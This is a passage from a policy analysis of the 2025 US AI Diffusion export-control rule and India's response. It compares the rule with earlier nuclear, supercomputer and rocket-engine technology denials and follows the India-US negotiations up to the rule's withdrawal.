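Chandak's prediction that global companies would gain an advantage is therefore more convincing than the idea that the 7% limit protected Indian ones. The rule also favoured some American cloud companies more than others. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, has both "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears" in its subtitle. The first implies that the rule suited Microsoft, although Microsoft had opposed it.

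Some Indian companies also earn money when American ones expand. *Reliance to Develop 168 MW Data Centre for Meta in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (Dey, 2026) reports that in June 2026, a year after the rule's withdrawal, Reliance agreed to build a 168-megawatt data centre and lease it to Meta. The site could hold 112,000 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each. Under the 7% limit, Meta would have needed the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s worldwide to fill it with AI chips. A strict limit on American companies would have reduced the competition Reliance faced as a cloud provider, but it could also have deprived Reliance of a tenant.

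Indian start-ups had less at stake than some commentators thought. The rule left them access to Meta's Llama models and to American-owned data centres, although The Secretariat's article, by an economist in New Delhi, warned that they could lose both. They were more likely to be affected indirectly, through higher prices. KNN India's *U.S. AI Chip Export Restrictions Threaten India’s AI & Tech Growth* (2025) reported concern that Indian businesses would have to pay more for GPUs. Operators that had to wait for licences might have passed the expense on to their customers.

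### Objections to rank, cost and delay

The companies that bought or sold AI chips talked about supply. Dua discussed volumes and exemptions, and Lodha even accepted the American case for preventing diversion. Chandak called the first tier "so-called friendly countries", which suggests some irritation at India's exclusion, but his specific complaints were about licences, delays and quantities. Investors' calls are poor evidence of whether the rule hurt national pride, because the callers wanted to know about earnings and executives who depended on American suppliers had little to gain from a quarrel with Washington.

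Das (2025), in *Trump, Biden moves steer India's AI policy*, reported that AI and semiconductor businesses were worried about India's ranking, and described a division of the world into friendly, neutral and hostile nations, with India among the neutral ones. Ajai Chowdhry, a founder of the technology company HCL, compared the rule to the controls on space and atomic energy that India had faced in the past. He also asked for larger government subsidies for Indian chip design, open to big companies as well as start-ups, in the hope of creating an Indian Nvidia within ten years.

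Nasscom, the main association of India's software and services companies, does not appear to have published a formal position on the rule. Its responsible-AI lead, Raj Shekhar, wrote about it in a personal capacity as a fellow of ORF America, a research institute in Washington. He saw "an excess of fear and unchecked paranoia" in the rule and considered India's treatment hard to justify, because India belonged to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia and had become a close strategic partner of the United States.

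Shekhar found the earlier controls on China understandable and would have accepted restrictions on intermediaries that helped China or Russia, provided that the United States had evidence against them. He proposed that Washington offer countries such as India and Brazil computing infrastructure in return for cooperation on AI safety, data for American researchers, duty-free entry for American AI products, or even reduced purchases from China. India would still have had to meet American conditions under this plan, but it could have bargained over them.

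## Comparisons with the nuclear and space technology denials

Chowdhry compared the AI Diffusion Rule with old controls on space and atomic energy, which are part of a history that Indians call technology denial. For decades, foreign governments refused to supply India with nuclear, space, computing and defence technology, especially after its nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998. But some of them also sold India restricted versions of what it wanted, and in 2008 they exempted it from one of their main nuclear rules. The chip rule resembles these compromises more than it resembles the outright refusals.

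### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1974 test

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must admit international inspectors. Raina (2022) describes this cut-off date as India's main objection. China, which had fought a border war with India in 1962, tested its first bomb in October 1964, so it could keep its weapons. India had not tested a device by the cut-off, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

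India had tried to get a different treaty. In 1965, India and seven other non-aligned countries proposed five principles, including a balance of obligations between states with and without nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly adopted them. V.C. Trivedi, an Indian delegate to the disarmament committee in Geneva (ENDC), later cited the Assembly's resolution as a guide to "the right solutions".

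The two sides also disagreed about peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for mining and excavation. The United States offered to provide the technology or the explosions commercially to countries without nuclear weapons. India rejected the idea in 1967 and 1968 as "atomic apartheid" and an "atomic commercial super-monopoly", according to *NPT@50*, a study of Indian archives by IDSA, which later examined the chip rule under the name MP-IDSA. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4. India was one of 21 countries that abstained, and it never signed the treaty.

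Secret papers from that April show that principle was only part of the reason. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1968), Haksar, the secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, advised judging the treaty "in terms of our own interests" and recalled that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan because it was "unequal and discriminatory". M.A. Husain, who had spoken for India in Geneva, privately thought the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable" and doubted that a treaty on the spread of weapons could be expected to deal with existing arsenals. He still advised India to keep arguing that it should, because this justified the refusal to sign. A committee of senior officials then told the delegation to support better disarmament terms while calling them insufficient.

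IDSA concludes that India used idealistic arguments to cover its national interest. That may be too cynical, since the treaty did favour China over India permanently, and a government can believe a complaint that is also useful. Still, the papers give reason not to treat talk of discrimination as a full account of what India wants. They also show that India's quiet diplomacy in 2025 was not new. Husain advised against bitterness towards the nuclear powers, and the delegation's final instructions were not to lead any effort to delay the treaty.

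India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974. According to Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (Takshashila, February 2026), the plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor and the heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. In 1992 the group made "full-scope safeguards" a condition of major nuclear sales, which meant that a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status had to open all its nuclear facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India could not do this without exposing its weapons programme.

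### Supercomputers and rocket engines

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a powerful American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP/24. US officials feared that Indian scientists might use it to design nuclear weapons, and the United States eventually sold India a smaller model, the X-MP/14, for weather forecasting. In 1988 India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build its own machines, the first of which, the PARAM 8000, was completed in 1991. MeitY reportedly discussed an Indian GPU with C-DAC in January 2025.

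The dispute over rocket engines began in 1991, when the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic engines and the knowledge to make them from Glavkosmos, a Soviet space-trading agency. These engines burn very cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen and help rockets carry heavier satellites. The United States said the deal violated the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among suppliers to limit missile exports, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations. Indians objected that such engines take too long to fuel to be much use in a missile. In 1993 Russia withdrew its agreement to share the know-how but still sold India complete engines.

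India therefore got a less powerful computer than it had sought, and engines without the means to make more. Both outcomes limited what it could build for itself, but neither was a complete denial.

### The 1998 tests and the 2008 waiver

India tested five more nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. The United States responded with economic sanctions and put many Indian nuclear, space and defence organisations on its Entity List, so exporters needed a licence to supply them.

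That autumn Jaswant Singh, an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee, defended the tests in the American journal Foreign Affairs. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) argued that most of the world had the protection of nuclear weapons, either its own or an ally's. Singh listed Europe, the Americas, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Australasia and China, and said only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

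Singh's complaint was about protection from attack, while the Indian delegates who spoke of "atomic apartheid" in the 1960s had objected to a monopoly on technology. The older phrase fits the chip rule better. Singh also insisted that India was already a nuclear-weapon state and that this was not "a status for others to grant", whereas Washington alone decided India's status under the chip rule.

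Not everyone accepted Singh's reasoning. A critic of the bomb wrote in the magazine *Himal* that the tests had nothing to do with the fight against nuclear apartheid, and that India was safer before them than it had been ten years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a new consensus on security and a "widespread public thirst for international recognition". In Brookings' *Engaging India* (2016), Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, traced them to long-festering differences. These explanations are compatible, and a wish for recognition could persist after India had the weapons.

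The United States and India began to settle the nuclear dispute in July 2005, when George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to work towards civilian nuclear trade. India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to IAEA inspection and promised to continue its moratorium on tests. In September 2008 the 45-member Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its requirement of full-scope safeguards for India. India could then buy reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an exemption no other country has received.

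The waiver did not make India an equal of the five recognised nuclear powers. India still had no recognised status under the treaty and was not a member of the group that had granted the exemption. It accepted this intermediate position, which suggests that it could tolerate graded access when that access was better than before and on its own terms. It had also given up very little of its weapons programme in return for the waiver.

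### Who made the comparison in 2025

Chowdhry called the rule "reminiscent of the export controls on Space and Atomic energy" in a statement that Digital Terminal published in full. He said it "brings us back to the old licensing regime to haunt us again", and that Indian engineers had overcome the earlier controls by creating their own technologies. He feared that other Western countries and China might impose similar limits, perhaps on the machines India needed for its planned chip factories. He thought both Washington and Beijing would resist India's rise.

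To protect India from "future sanctions", he wanted Indian chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design that companies can use without paying licence fees. The Indian Institute of Technology in Madras had already designed processors using it. He also proposed raising the government's design subsidy from ₹30 crore to between ₹50 crore and ₹150 crore.

His remedy would have given India more control over chip design but not over manufacture. An advanced Indian chip would still have needed a foreign factory, and if that factory used American technology, the rule's licence requirement could have applied to the chip as well. The ₹150 crore was also a modest sum, worth about $17 million at the time, while Nvidia spent almost $13 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025.

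Prasad, Reddy and Panicker, three researchers at the Takshashila Institution, made a different nuclear comparison in The Hindu in June 2025, after the rule's withdrawal. In *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, they expected US controls on AI to continue "in different forms". According to Vajiram IAS's *Fathoming America's Plan to Manage AI Proliferation* (2025), a summary for Indian civil service candidates, they argued that the Biden administration had mistakenly treated AI like nuclear technology. They saw AI as mainly civilian and its development as international and collaborative. They also worried that proposals to track chips' location and restrict their use through features built into the hardware could threaten a buyer's strategic autonomy.

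Chowdhry complained that the United States was treating India as it had before. The Hindu made a claim about the technology, and its argument did not depend on India having been refused reactors or rocket engines in the past. The summary does not mention past grievances.

The table compares their statements with those of ten other Indian speakers or groups of authors who commented on the rule.

| Speaker or authors | Date | Recalled past denial? | Main request or concern |
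|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed officials, to PTI | 16 January 2025 | No | Assessing the impact |
| Unnamed official, to the Economic Times | January 2025 | No | Raising the matter through iCET |
| Ashwini Vaishnaw, MeitY | January 2025 | No | Consultation; an Indian GPU |
| Abhishek Singh, MeitY | Early 2025 | No | Talks to ease the curbs |
| Jitin Prasada, MeitY | March and July 2025 | No | No request; listed Indian programmes |
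| Ajai Chowdhry, HCL | January 2025 | Yes | Indian chips and larger subsidies |
| Ashok Chandak, IESA | January 2025 | No | Licences, delays and limits on expansion |
| Sanjay Lodha and Hirdey Vikram, Netweb | 20 January 2025 | No | Expected no harm |
| Tarun Dua, E2E Networks | 22 January 2025 | No | Expected no immediate harm |
| Sahu and Rao, Takshashila | 31 January 2025 | No | How India could buy chips under the rule |
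| Raj Shekhar, ORF America | 2025 | No | Computing infrastructure in return for cooperation |
| Prasad and colleagues, Takshashila | June 2025 | No, but compared AI with nuclear technology | New controls built into chips |

Only one of the twelve, Chowdhry, recalled India's earlier experience. Three (Abhishek Singh, Shekhar and the Economic Times official) wanted relief or a bargain with the United States. Two (Chowdhry and Vaishnaw) spoke of Indian chips, though Vaishnaw may not have meant his GPU as an answer to the rule.

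These counts do not measure Indian opinion. They cover only twelve statements, nearly all in English, which leaves out most of what Indians wrote and broadcast in other languages. The sources also overlap. At least three of the five government entries come from MeitY, and two of the three groups of analysts worked at Takshashila. A "no" applies only to the words that were published or summarised, and newspapers quoted some officials for a sentence or less. The businessmen who were reassuring investors had little reason to bring up 1974.

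None of the twelve speakers is known to have used the word "apartheid" about the chip rule, though someone else may have. The nuclear disputes seem to have had little influence on what most of the twelve asked for.

### The nuclear delisting of January 2025

The United States issued the chip rule in the same week that it removed three Indian organisations from the Entity List. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had announced the change in New Delhi on 6 January. The Wire's *US NSA Announces Easing of Export Controls on Indian Entities* quotes him as promising to remove "long-standing regulations" that had prevented nuclear cooperation. He attributed the change to India's openness with the administration over four years.

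BIS announced the delisting on 15 January, two days after it released the chip rule. The Federal Register (2025) notice, which took effect on 16 January, names the three organisations as Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center (IGCAR) and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center (BARC). American exporters previously needed a licence to send them anything covered by US export regulations, whatever its purpose.

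BIS did not remove everything. It kept on the list:

- nuclear reactors outside IAEA safeguards, except the first two units at Kudankulam;
- plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel and enriching uranium;
- heavy-water plants and the ammonia plants beside them.

Exporters also still needed a licence for anything they knew would go into nuclear weapons work or unsafeguarded nuclear activities, whoever the Indian buyer was. BARC runs facilities of this kind, so even after the old restriction was removed, an American company could ship ordinary laboratory equipment to one part of the organisation but needed permission to supply another.

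There is no evidence that Washington intended the delisting as compensation for the chip caps, though it might look that way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) gives energy cooperation and critical mineral supplies as the reasons. The administration was also in its last week and had an obvious motive to finish several pieces of business at once.

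The press release shows how officials thought about access. In the same action, BIS added eleven Chinese organisations to the list, ten of them for AI research that it said supported China's military. Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau, described the additions as consequences for China and the removals as "incentives for working with the U.S." He was talking about nuclear laboratories, but the chip rule also rewarded cooperation by giving a larger allocation to countries that provided satisfactory assurances.

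Both policies may also have come up in the talks of 6 January. The White House's list of that day's results included a planned agreement between the governments on AI investment and on "aligning protections around the diffusion of AI technology". This makes it somewhat more likely that Sullivan told his hosts about the coming rule, although the list includes nothing about caps or India's second-tier placement.

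### How far the comparison holds

The nuclear controls and the chip rule both sorted countries by how far suppliers trusted them. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* described the rule's three groups as based on "levels of trust". In both cases the suppliers feared that a civilian technology would end up in military use, and India had no say in how countries were sorted.

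The rule's cloud route also closely resembled the old American offer of peaceful nuclear explosions. The offer would have let India buy the benefits of the explosions without controlling the technology, and the cloud route would have let Indian customers rent computing power on similar terms. An Indian who objected to the offer as a commercial monopoly could have objected to the cloud route for the same reason.

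Singh's map of nuclear protection also resembles the first tier. Fifteen of the tier's eighteen members were military allies of the United States, twelve of them in NATO and the others Australia, Japan and South Korea. But the resemblance is only partial, because BIS put the other nineteen American allies in NATO, including Poland and Portugal, in the second tier. Singh counted India as one of only three undeclared nuclear powers outside the treaty, with Israel and Pakistan, whereas the chip rule grouped it with about 120 countries, many of them closer to Washington.

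India had also done nothing to provoke the rule. The suppliers tightened nuclear controls because India had tested a device, and the 1998 sanctions followed more tests. The AI controls were aimed at China from the start, and Carnegie India (2023) noted that those in force before the rule had largely targeted Chinese entities. Indians could therefore find the cap less insulting than the nuclear sanctions, as Netweb's chairman apparently did, or more unfair, because it restricted India over China's conduct.

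The chip rule allowed India to buy much more than the nuclear controls had. After 1992, India could buy almost no nuclear equipment from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group unless it accepted inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The chip rule's country allocation alone far exceeded what the IndiaAI Mission still had to install. The conditions for buying more chips were also much lighter. BIS wanted security and reporting from data-centre operators, while the nuclear powers had wanted India to give up its weapons.

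The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a cut-off date that India could never meet. The chip rule had no such barrier, and Digital Terminal reported that countries could change tiers as their strategic relations and export controls developed. But the nuclear precedent gave India reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. ThePrint's *US lifts curbs on BARC & 2 other Indian nuclear entities* noted that the delisting came nearly sixteen years after the civil nuclear deal. Even a three-year delay would have outlasted the chip allocation.

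Removing restrictions did not guarantee trade either. The Wire's *US Removes Three Indian Entities* identified India's liability law as another major obstacle to American reactors in the country. The law allows the operator of a nuclear plant to seek compensation from its suppliers after an accident. Sullivan acknowledged that the two governments had not fully realised the vision of 2005.

The United States issued the chip rule alone, whereas the nuclear restrictions rested on a treaty and a group of suppliers. The rule was still hard to evade, because the best AI chips were American designs, but it was easier to undo. The Trump administration could withdraw it by itself, while the nuclear waiver had needed the consent of 45 governments.

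The sale of the smaller Cray is a better precedent than the sanctions of 1974 or 1998. India wanted the most capable American machine and received a less capable one, for a purpose Washington had approved. An Indian company approved under the chip rule would have been in a similar position, with enough chips for a large data centre but about a year behind the leaders. A year is a long time in AI, but the delays in India's nuclear and space programmes were much longer.

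### Whether denial made India self-reliant

Chowdhry thought that because India had come through the old controls successfully, a new one might be an opportunity. Goswami examines this idea across several technologies and mostly agrees. He argues that denial works best when a few cooperating countries control the supply and the target has neither strong research nor other partners. India had strong research, and it mastered the whole nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium to reprocessing, while ISRO developed rockets that now compete for foreign customers. He concludes that denial strengthened India's nuclear programme and that the 2008 agreement "basically admitted defeat".

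He also acknowledges that the nuclear work took decades and drew money away from other development, and that foreign help could have saved much of that time. ISRO had to reinvent equipment that other countries already sold. India's cryogenic engine first flew successfully in January 2014, more than twenty years after Russia dropped its plan to transfer the know-how. If India had taken that long to develop a substitute for a restricted AI chip, buyers elsewhere would have replaced their chips many times in the meantime.

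Goswami's cases do not show that denial caused the success. India was building a nuclear programme well before anyone refused to supply it. According to Weiss's *India and the NPT*, the physicist Homi Bhabha proposed a nuclear research institute in 1944, it opened the following year, and India passed its first Atomic Energy Act in 1948. By 1974 India had also received years of foreign help, including the Canadian reactor and American heavy water used for that year's nuclear test. Russia sold ISRO engines even after the dispute over know-how. Indian engineers might have done as well, or better, with more access to foreign technology.

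Some of the history in the study is also unreliable. Goswami writes that Russia could help India's nuclear programme at key moments because it was not yet in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the Soviet Union was a founding member. He dates the American controls on supercomputers to the 1990s in one place and to the tests of 1998 in another, although C-DAC had already built the PARAM by then. He calls his recommended split of 60% for domestic research and 40% for other suppliers illustrative, yet he says ISRO roughly followed it and gives no budget figures.

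He advises countries imposing controls on a target with strong research to set a time limit and offer incentives for cooperation. The country allocation in the rule that Indians were criticising had both features. He might still object to the rule's breadth, since he also favours narrow controls on critical technologies.

According to Vajiram IAS, Prasad and colleagues made a similar case about China, where they saw DeepSeek's efficient model, R1, as a result of American restrictions. But DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, including a version Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier limits. DeepSeek is an example of what a company can do with restricted access, which the rule offered India, but it is little evidence of how a company would manage with none.

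Supercomputing is the closest of Goswami's cases to AI, and there India's self-reliance is weakest. He reports that the National Supercomputing Mission, which India launched in 2015, has installed 37 machines with a combined speed of about 40 petaflops, or 40,000 trillion operations per second, and that about half their content is Indian. Supercomputer rankings usually use 64-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can reach 67 trillion operations per second. On that basis,

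40,000 ÷ 67 ≈ 600 H100s.

By a rough comparison of peak speeds, the 27 years of work after C-DAC's founding and the decade of the mission that followed produced about a third of the computing power that one Indian company could have imported each year without a licence under the chip rule. Goswami concedes that India still has a long way to go. His best example of its progress, a machine called AIRAWAT that ranked 75th in the world, runs on Nvidia's A100 chips.

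## The attempt to negotiate a better position

Prime Minister Narendra Modi met Donald Trump at the White House on 13 February 2025, a month after BIS released the rule and three months before exporters had to comply. In a joint statement, they launched TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology"), the successor to iCET (PMINDIA, 2025). They did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule in the statement, but their promises about AI gave Indians a new argument against the cap. By late April, India was reportedly seeking the same access to American technology as close US allies.

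### What Modi and Trump promised

The "central pillar" of TRUST was a plan for large-scale US-origin AI infrastructure in India. By the end of 2025, the two governments would work with companies to produce a roadmap identifying obstacles to "financing, building, powering, and connecting" it. They would also cooperate on access to "compute and processors for AI", while addressing the "protections and controls necessary" to keep the technology safe. Separately, the leaders wanted their governments to "redouble efforts to address export controls".

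These promises were hard to reconcile with a cap, because the better the roadmap worked, the sooner India would reach its limits. The list of obstacles covered money, construction, electricity and networks, but not permission to buy the chips, which only Washington could give. Still, the promises did not directly contradict the rule, which left room for several very large data centres in India. An Indian negotiator could cite the statement as a reason to lift the cap, and an American could answer that the cap was one of the "protections and controls".

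The leaders also recalled that India had Strategic Trade Authorization-1 status. This licence exception, which the United States extended to India in 2018, lets American companies export many sensitive goods there without individual licences, as they can to close allies. India therefore ranked near the top of that tiered system, but the AI Diffusion Rule placed it in the middle tier.

*100 Days of TRUST and Trump* (Chaudhuri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) draws on conversations with officials from both countries. One negotiator said the technology section had been relatively easy to agree on, and another official said that "the Trump team went much further than we expected". The section may have been easy to agree on partly because it left the chip rule for later.

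Chaudhuri and his colleagues at the research centre Carnegie India also reported a complaint about status. Indians had thought of iCET as a business-class corridor, but the rule had put them at the "back of coach". India's supporters in the Biden White House had apparently lost the argument to officials whose main concern was China. The grievance arose from promises of better treatment made to India over the previous two years, not from the events of 1974 or 1998.

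In January, an Indian official expected to raise the rule through the two countries' national security advisers. By April that route was uncertain, because Trump's adviser had postponed an April visit to India and the governments had not announced who would run the TRUST initiative. Officials were discussing whether to have the deputy advisers run it, which Chaudhuri and colleagues thought would be a mistake.

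### The meeting of 10 April

Carnegie India held a "Track 1.5" meeting on the AI roadmap in New Delhi on 10 April, during its Global Technology Summit, which the Ministry of External Affairs co-hosted. In such meetings, officials talk with companies and independent experts without committing their governments. Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) published the conclusions twelve days later in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*. According to them, the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American companies' data centres and AI model development in the country, both of which TRUST was supposed to encourage.

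One executive at an American semiconductor company predicted that India would soon reach the cap, because demand was growing for next-generation chips to run AI models and agents and India could import only about 17,000 of them. The 7% limit per country might also affect American cloud companies' investment plans, especially if they already had many data centres in India.

The figure of 17,000 implies a very powerful chip:

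790,000,000 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 46,500 TPP,

or about 2.9 times an H100. It is lower than the 22,000 or so B200s that the country allocation would have covered, so the executive was probably thinking of a still newer model. The total computing power would have been the same, but a buyer who counted chips would have reached the limit sooner.

That could have mattered to the IndiaAI Mission, which counted chips. The Mainstream's *India is exploring talks with the US to ease the Biden-era cap* (2025) reported that the government expected offers of another 15,000 GPUs in a second round of bidding. If all of them were newly imported under the country allocation, they would have used 30% of it if they were H100s, or 88% if they were as powerful as the executive's chips. The first round had brought in a mixture of old and new models, so the share would probably have been closer to the lower figure. The executive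 also worked for a company that wanted to sell more chips. The warning about the cap was plausible for 2026 or 2027, but the government's purchases did not yet support it.

Chaudhuri and Mohanty called the rule's purpose of stopping chip trafficking and the movement of AI training to hostile countries "sound". They did not ask Washington to abandon the controls, but reported general agreement that it should revise the rule in light of TRUST. They first recommended basing the caps and the classification of countries on population, the scale of AI adoption and "friendliness" to the United States. They also recommended simplifying the paperwork, because most of the companies concerned already had safeguards against diversion.

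A population criterion would have helped India, because the rule gave every second-tier country the same basic allocation, which came to about 34 H100s per million people in India and more than 8,000 per million in Singapore. But a cap based on population alone would also have favoured Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. Adding AI adoption as a criterion would have helped India against most of these countries, and adding "friendliness" might have helped it against Pakistan. Friendliness was a risky criterion, however, because India still bought Russian weapons and would be compared with Poland and Portugal, two NATO members in the same tier.

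All three criteria would have kept a system in which Washington ranked other countries. In the 1960s, India's delegates had objected to a permanent division between countries with and without nuclear weapons. The participants in April 2025 wanted a higher tier for India, or at least a larger quota, but did not reject the tiers themselves. They were not speaking for the Indian government, and some of them were American. But Indian officials were present, and India's foreign ministry had helped organise the summit, so the recommendation was unlikely to be far outside what New Delhi could accept.

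### Parity in the trade talks

India's commerce ministry was negotiating a trade agreement, and Modi and Trump wanted the first part of it by the autumn. Rediff Money's *India Seeks Tech Parity with US in Trade Pact Talks* (2025), a PTI story from 27 April, reported that India was "likely to ask" the United States to ease export controls and treat it like Australia, Britain and Japan. The request would cover AI, semiconductors, telecom equipment, biotechnology, pharmaceuticals and quantum computing. A day later, Financial Express' *Trade deal with US* (2025) reported that India was seeking "parity treatment" in high technology and wanted to use the talks to settle a long-standing problem of restricted access.

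Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the ministry declined to comment to PTI. PTI described a request that India had yet to make, while the Financial Express described one already under way. The reports are good evidence of what Indian negotiators wanted, but weaker evidence that they had asked the US for it.

Australia, Britain and Japan were in the first tier. If parity included AI chips, India was asking to join them there, which would have removed its country allocation and let Indian companies apply for universal validated end user (UVEU) status. That would have gone further than the recommendations of 10 April, which could have left India in the second tier with a larger quota. But neither report mentioned the chip rule, and the sources may have meant a much broader set of controls.

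The three allies did not all have the same access either. According to Ajay Srivastava, founder of the Global Trade Research Initiative (GTRI), an Indian think tank, about 80% of American defence exports to Australia and Britain had needed no individual licence since September 2024. That change was part of AUKUS, a security pact that does not include Japan. "Parity" with the three could therefore have meant several things, and India would have had to specify which kind of access it wanted.

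Srivastava doubted that Washington would agree to full parity. He thought American officials might raise concerns about India's export controls, intellectual property protection, cybersecurity standards and military ties with Russia. He thought they might offer a trusted-partner programme, licences for particular projects or wider exemptions for selected Indian organisations. These would have made access easier in some cases while leaving India in the second tier, much as the rule already did for companies that qualified for national validated end user (NVEU) status.

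India's request on chips also competed with its other requests, which Rediff Money said included lower American duties on textiles, jewellery, leather goods, shrimp and other products. The United States bought about 18% of India's goods exports, and Trump had suspended his new tariffs for only 90 days, so tariffs were an immediate threat to Indian exporters. The government had decided in January, however, that the chip limits were not a crisis.

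India may also have been considering separate talks on the cap. The Mainstream attributed this to unnamed insiders, who said Vice President J.D. Vance's visit in late April had created an opening. The article wrongly gave the cap as 50,000 GPUs a year and did not say what India would offer in return.

### A bilateral deal under the rule

India could also have sought better terms without asking Washington to change the rule. Jenner & Block, an American law firm, noted that second-tier countries could raise their caps by reaching an understanding with the US government. Such an understanding could have doubled India's country allocation and made it easier for companies to gain NVEU status.

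*India needs a strategy reboot after US AI controls* (Poch, 2025) recommends this kind of negotiation. The website Khmer Post Asia published the article in March under Poch's byline but credited the East Asia Forum, an Australian policy site, so Poch may not have written it. The article argues that India should "co-opt" the American framework through a bilateral arrangement that lets companies from both countries work together without regulatory obstacles. It also argues that TRUST and the earlier cooperation created enough confidence for the two governments to negotiate the licences.

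The article's proposal rests on the wrong part of the rule, the old general validated end user programme, whose relevance Sahu and Rao had doubted. The provisions on government assurances and NVEU status would have been a firmer basis, because BIS had stated what a country could gain from them.

The article also recalls earlier American restrictions on civilian nuclear reactors and cryogenic rocket engines, and warns that the new rule would raise doubts about the United States as a technology partner. Ajai Chowdhry had used the same history to argue for Indian chips, whereas the article uses it to argue for a deal with Washington. The memory of these restrictions therefore does not by itself explain which policy an Indian writer preferred.

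### What Washington might have asked in return

By the end of April, American officials were considering whether to replace the tiers with a worldwide licensing system centred on such deals between governments, according to Freifeld's *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in March that he wanted export controls to be part of trade talks. The Biden administration had also wanted leverage for deals with individual countries, which *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) lists among the rule's three priorities.

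Ending the tiers would have removed India's second-tier label but not necessarily improved its access to chips. Freifeld also reported a proposal to cut the exemption for small orders from about 1,700 H100s to 500. E2E Networks, a modest company by international standards, already had about twice that many H100s and H200s.

The United States was most likely to demand security conditions. The rule already contained several, and Modi and Trump had endorsed "verified technology vendors" in their statement. Srivastava expected the Americans to question how well India enforced its export controls. To satisfy them, India might have had to police re-exports more strictly and align its controls with American ones, including those on Russia. This would have tested India's strategic autonomy more than a reporting requirement for data centres, because it would have limited India's dealings with Russia,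 a long-standing arms supplier.

Washington also had commercial demands. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) complained that India's average tariff was 17%, against 3.3% in the United States, and that its average tariff on farm goods was 39%, against 5%. *Lift trade barriers, boost US imports, Vance tells India* (Laskar and Sengupta, 2025) reported that Vance, speaking in Jaipur on 22 April, urged India to drop non-tariff barriers and buy more American energy and military equipment. Officials told Chaudhuri and colleagues that progress on trade and on India's nuclear liability law would affect everything else in the joint statement. An Indian concession on apple imports or nuclear liability might therefore have helped India obtain chips, although no one had published terms for such an exchange.

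Bloomberg's *US Seeks India Trade Deal on E-Commerce, Crops and Data Storage* (2025) reported that data storage was among the 19 subjects of the trade talks. In January, India had published draft rules that could require companies to keep some personal data in the country. Poch's article warned that these rules and the 7% limit together might make it practically impossible for American companies to build data centres in India. That overstates the conflict, because the limit applied to AI computing power and not to the ordinary servers that store most data. The article proposed an agreement on data flows modelled on the US-EU Privacy Shield, an unfortunate choice because the EU's highest court had struck down the Privacy Shield in 2020 over American surveillance.

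Some of the pressure for concessions on data came from Indians and from companies working in India. Industry representatives at the April meeting criticised the proposed storage rules and wanted more access to government datasets. Shekhar had suggested offering data to American researchers as part of a bargain, and he cited a proposal in the press that India use its "continental size datasets" to negotiate for GPUs. He also thought Washington could ask for opportunities to set up research centres or factories in India.

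Indian writers objected more to how the United States might use its conditions. Shekhar rejected the idea that some 150 countries deserved restrictions because they were less aligned with the United States. Participants on 10 April strongly opposed export controls on models with published weights. The rule already exempted these models, but Indian developers were building on them and wanted an assurance that the exemption would last. After the rule's repeal, the Indian magazine Swarajya warned that American terms could undermine partner countries' autonomy.

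None of these writers is known to have made accepting US security checks on data centres a matter of principle. Ministers faced the harder choices, which concerned Russia, farm tariffs and control over Indian data. ORF America's *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, which later proposed an Indian-American "trusted corridor", acknowledged that the Indian state would have to negotiate its own assurances and perhaps change its regulations to match. It cited the nuclear agreement of 2005 to 2008 as a precedent and noted that it had taken a push from the White House to get protected technology to India.

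## The rule's withdrawal and India's chip access afterwards

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, before India and the United States had published any terms for easing it. American companies could again sell AI chips to Indian buyers without counting them against a quota. Indian analysts soon asked what would replace the rule, but BIS took another eighteen months to repeal it formally.

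### The announcement and the slow repeal

In its press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS had not called its country groups "tiers" in January, but it now adopted the commentators' label to criticise the previous administration.

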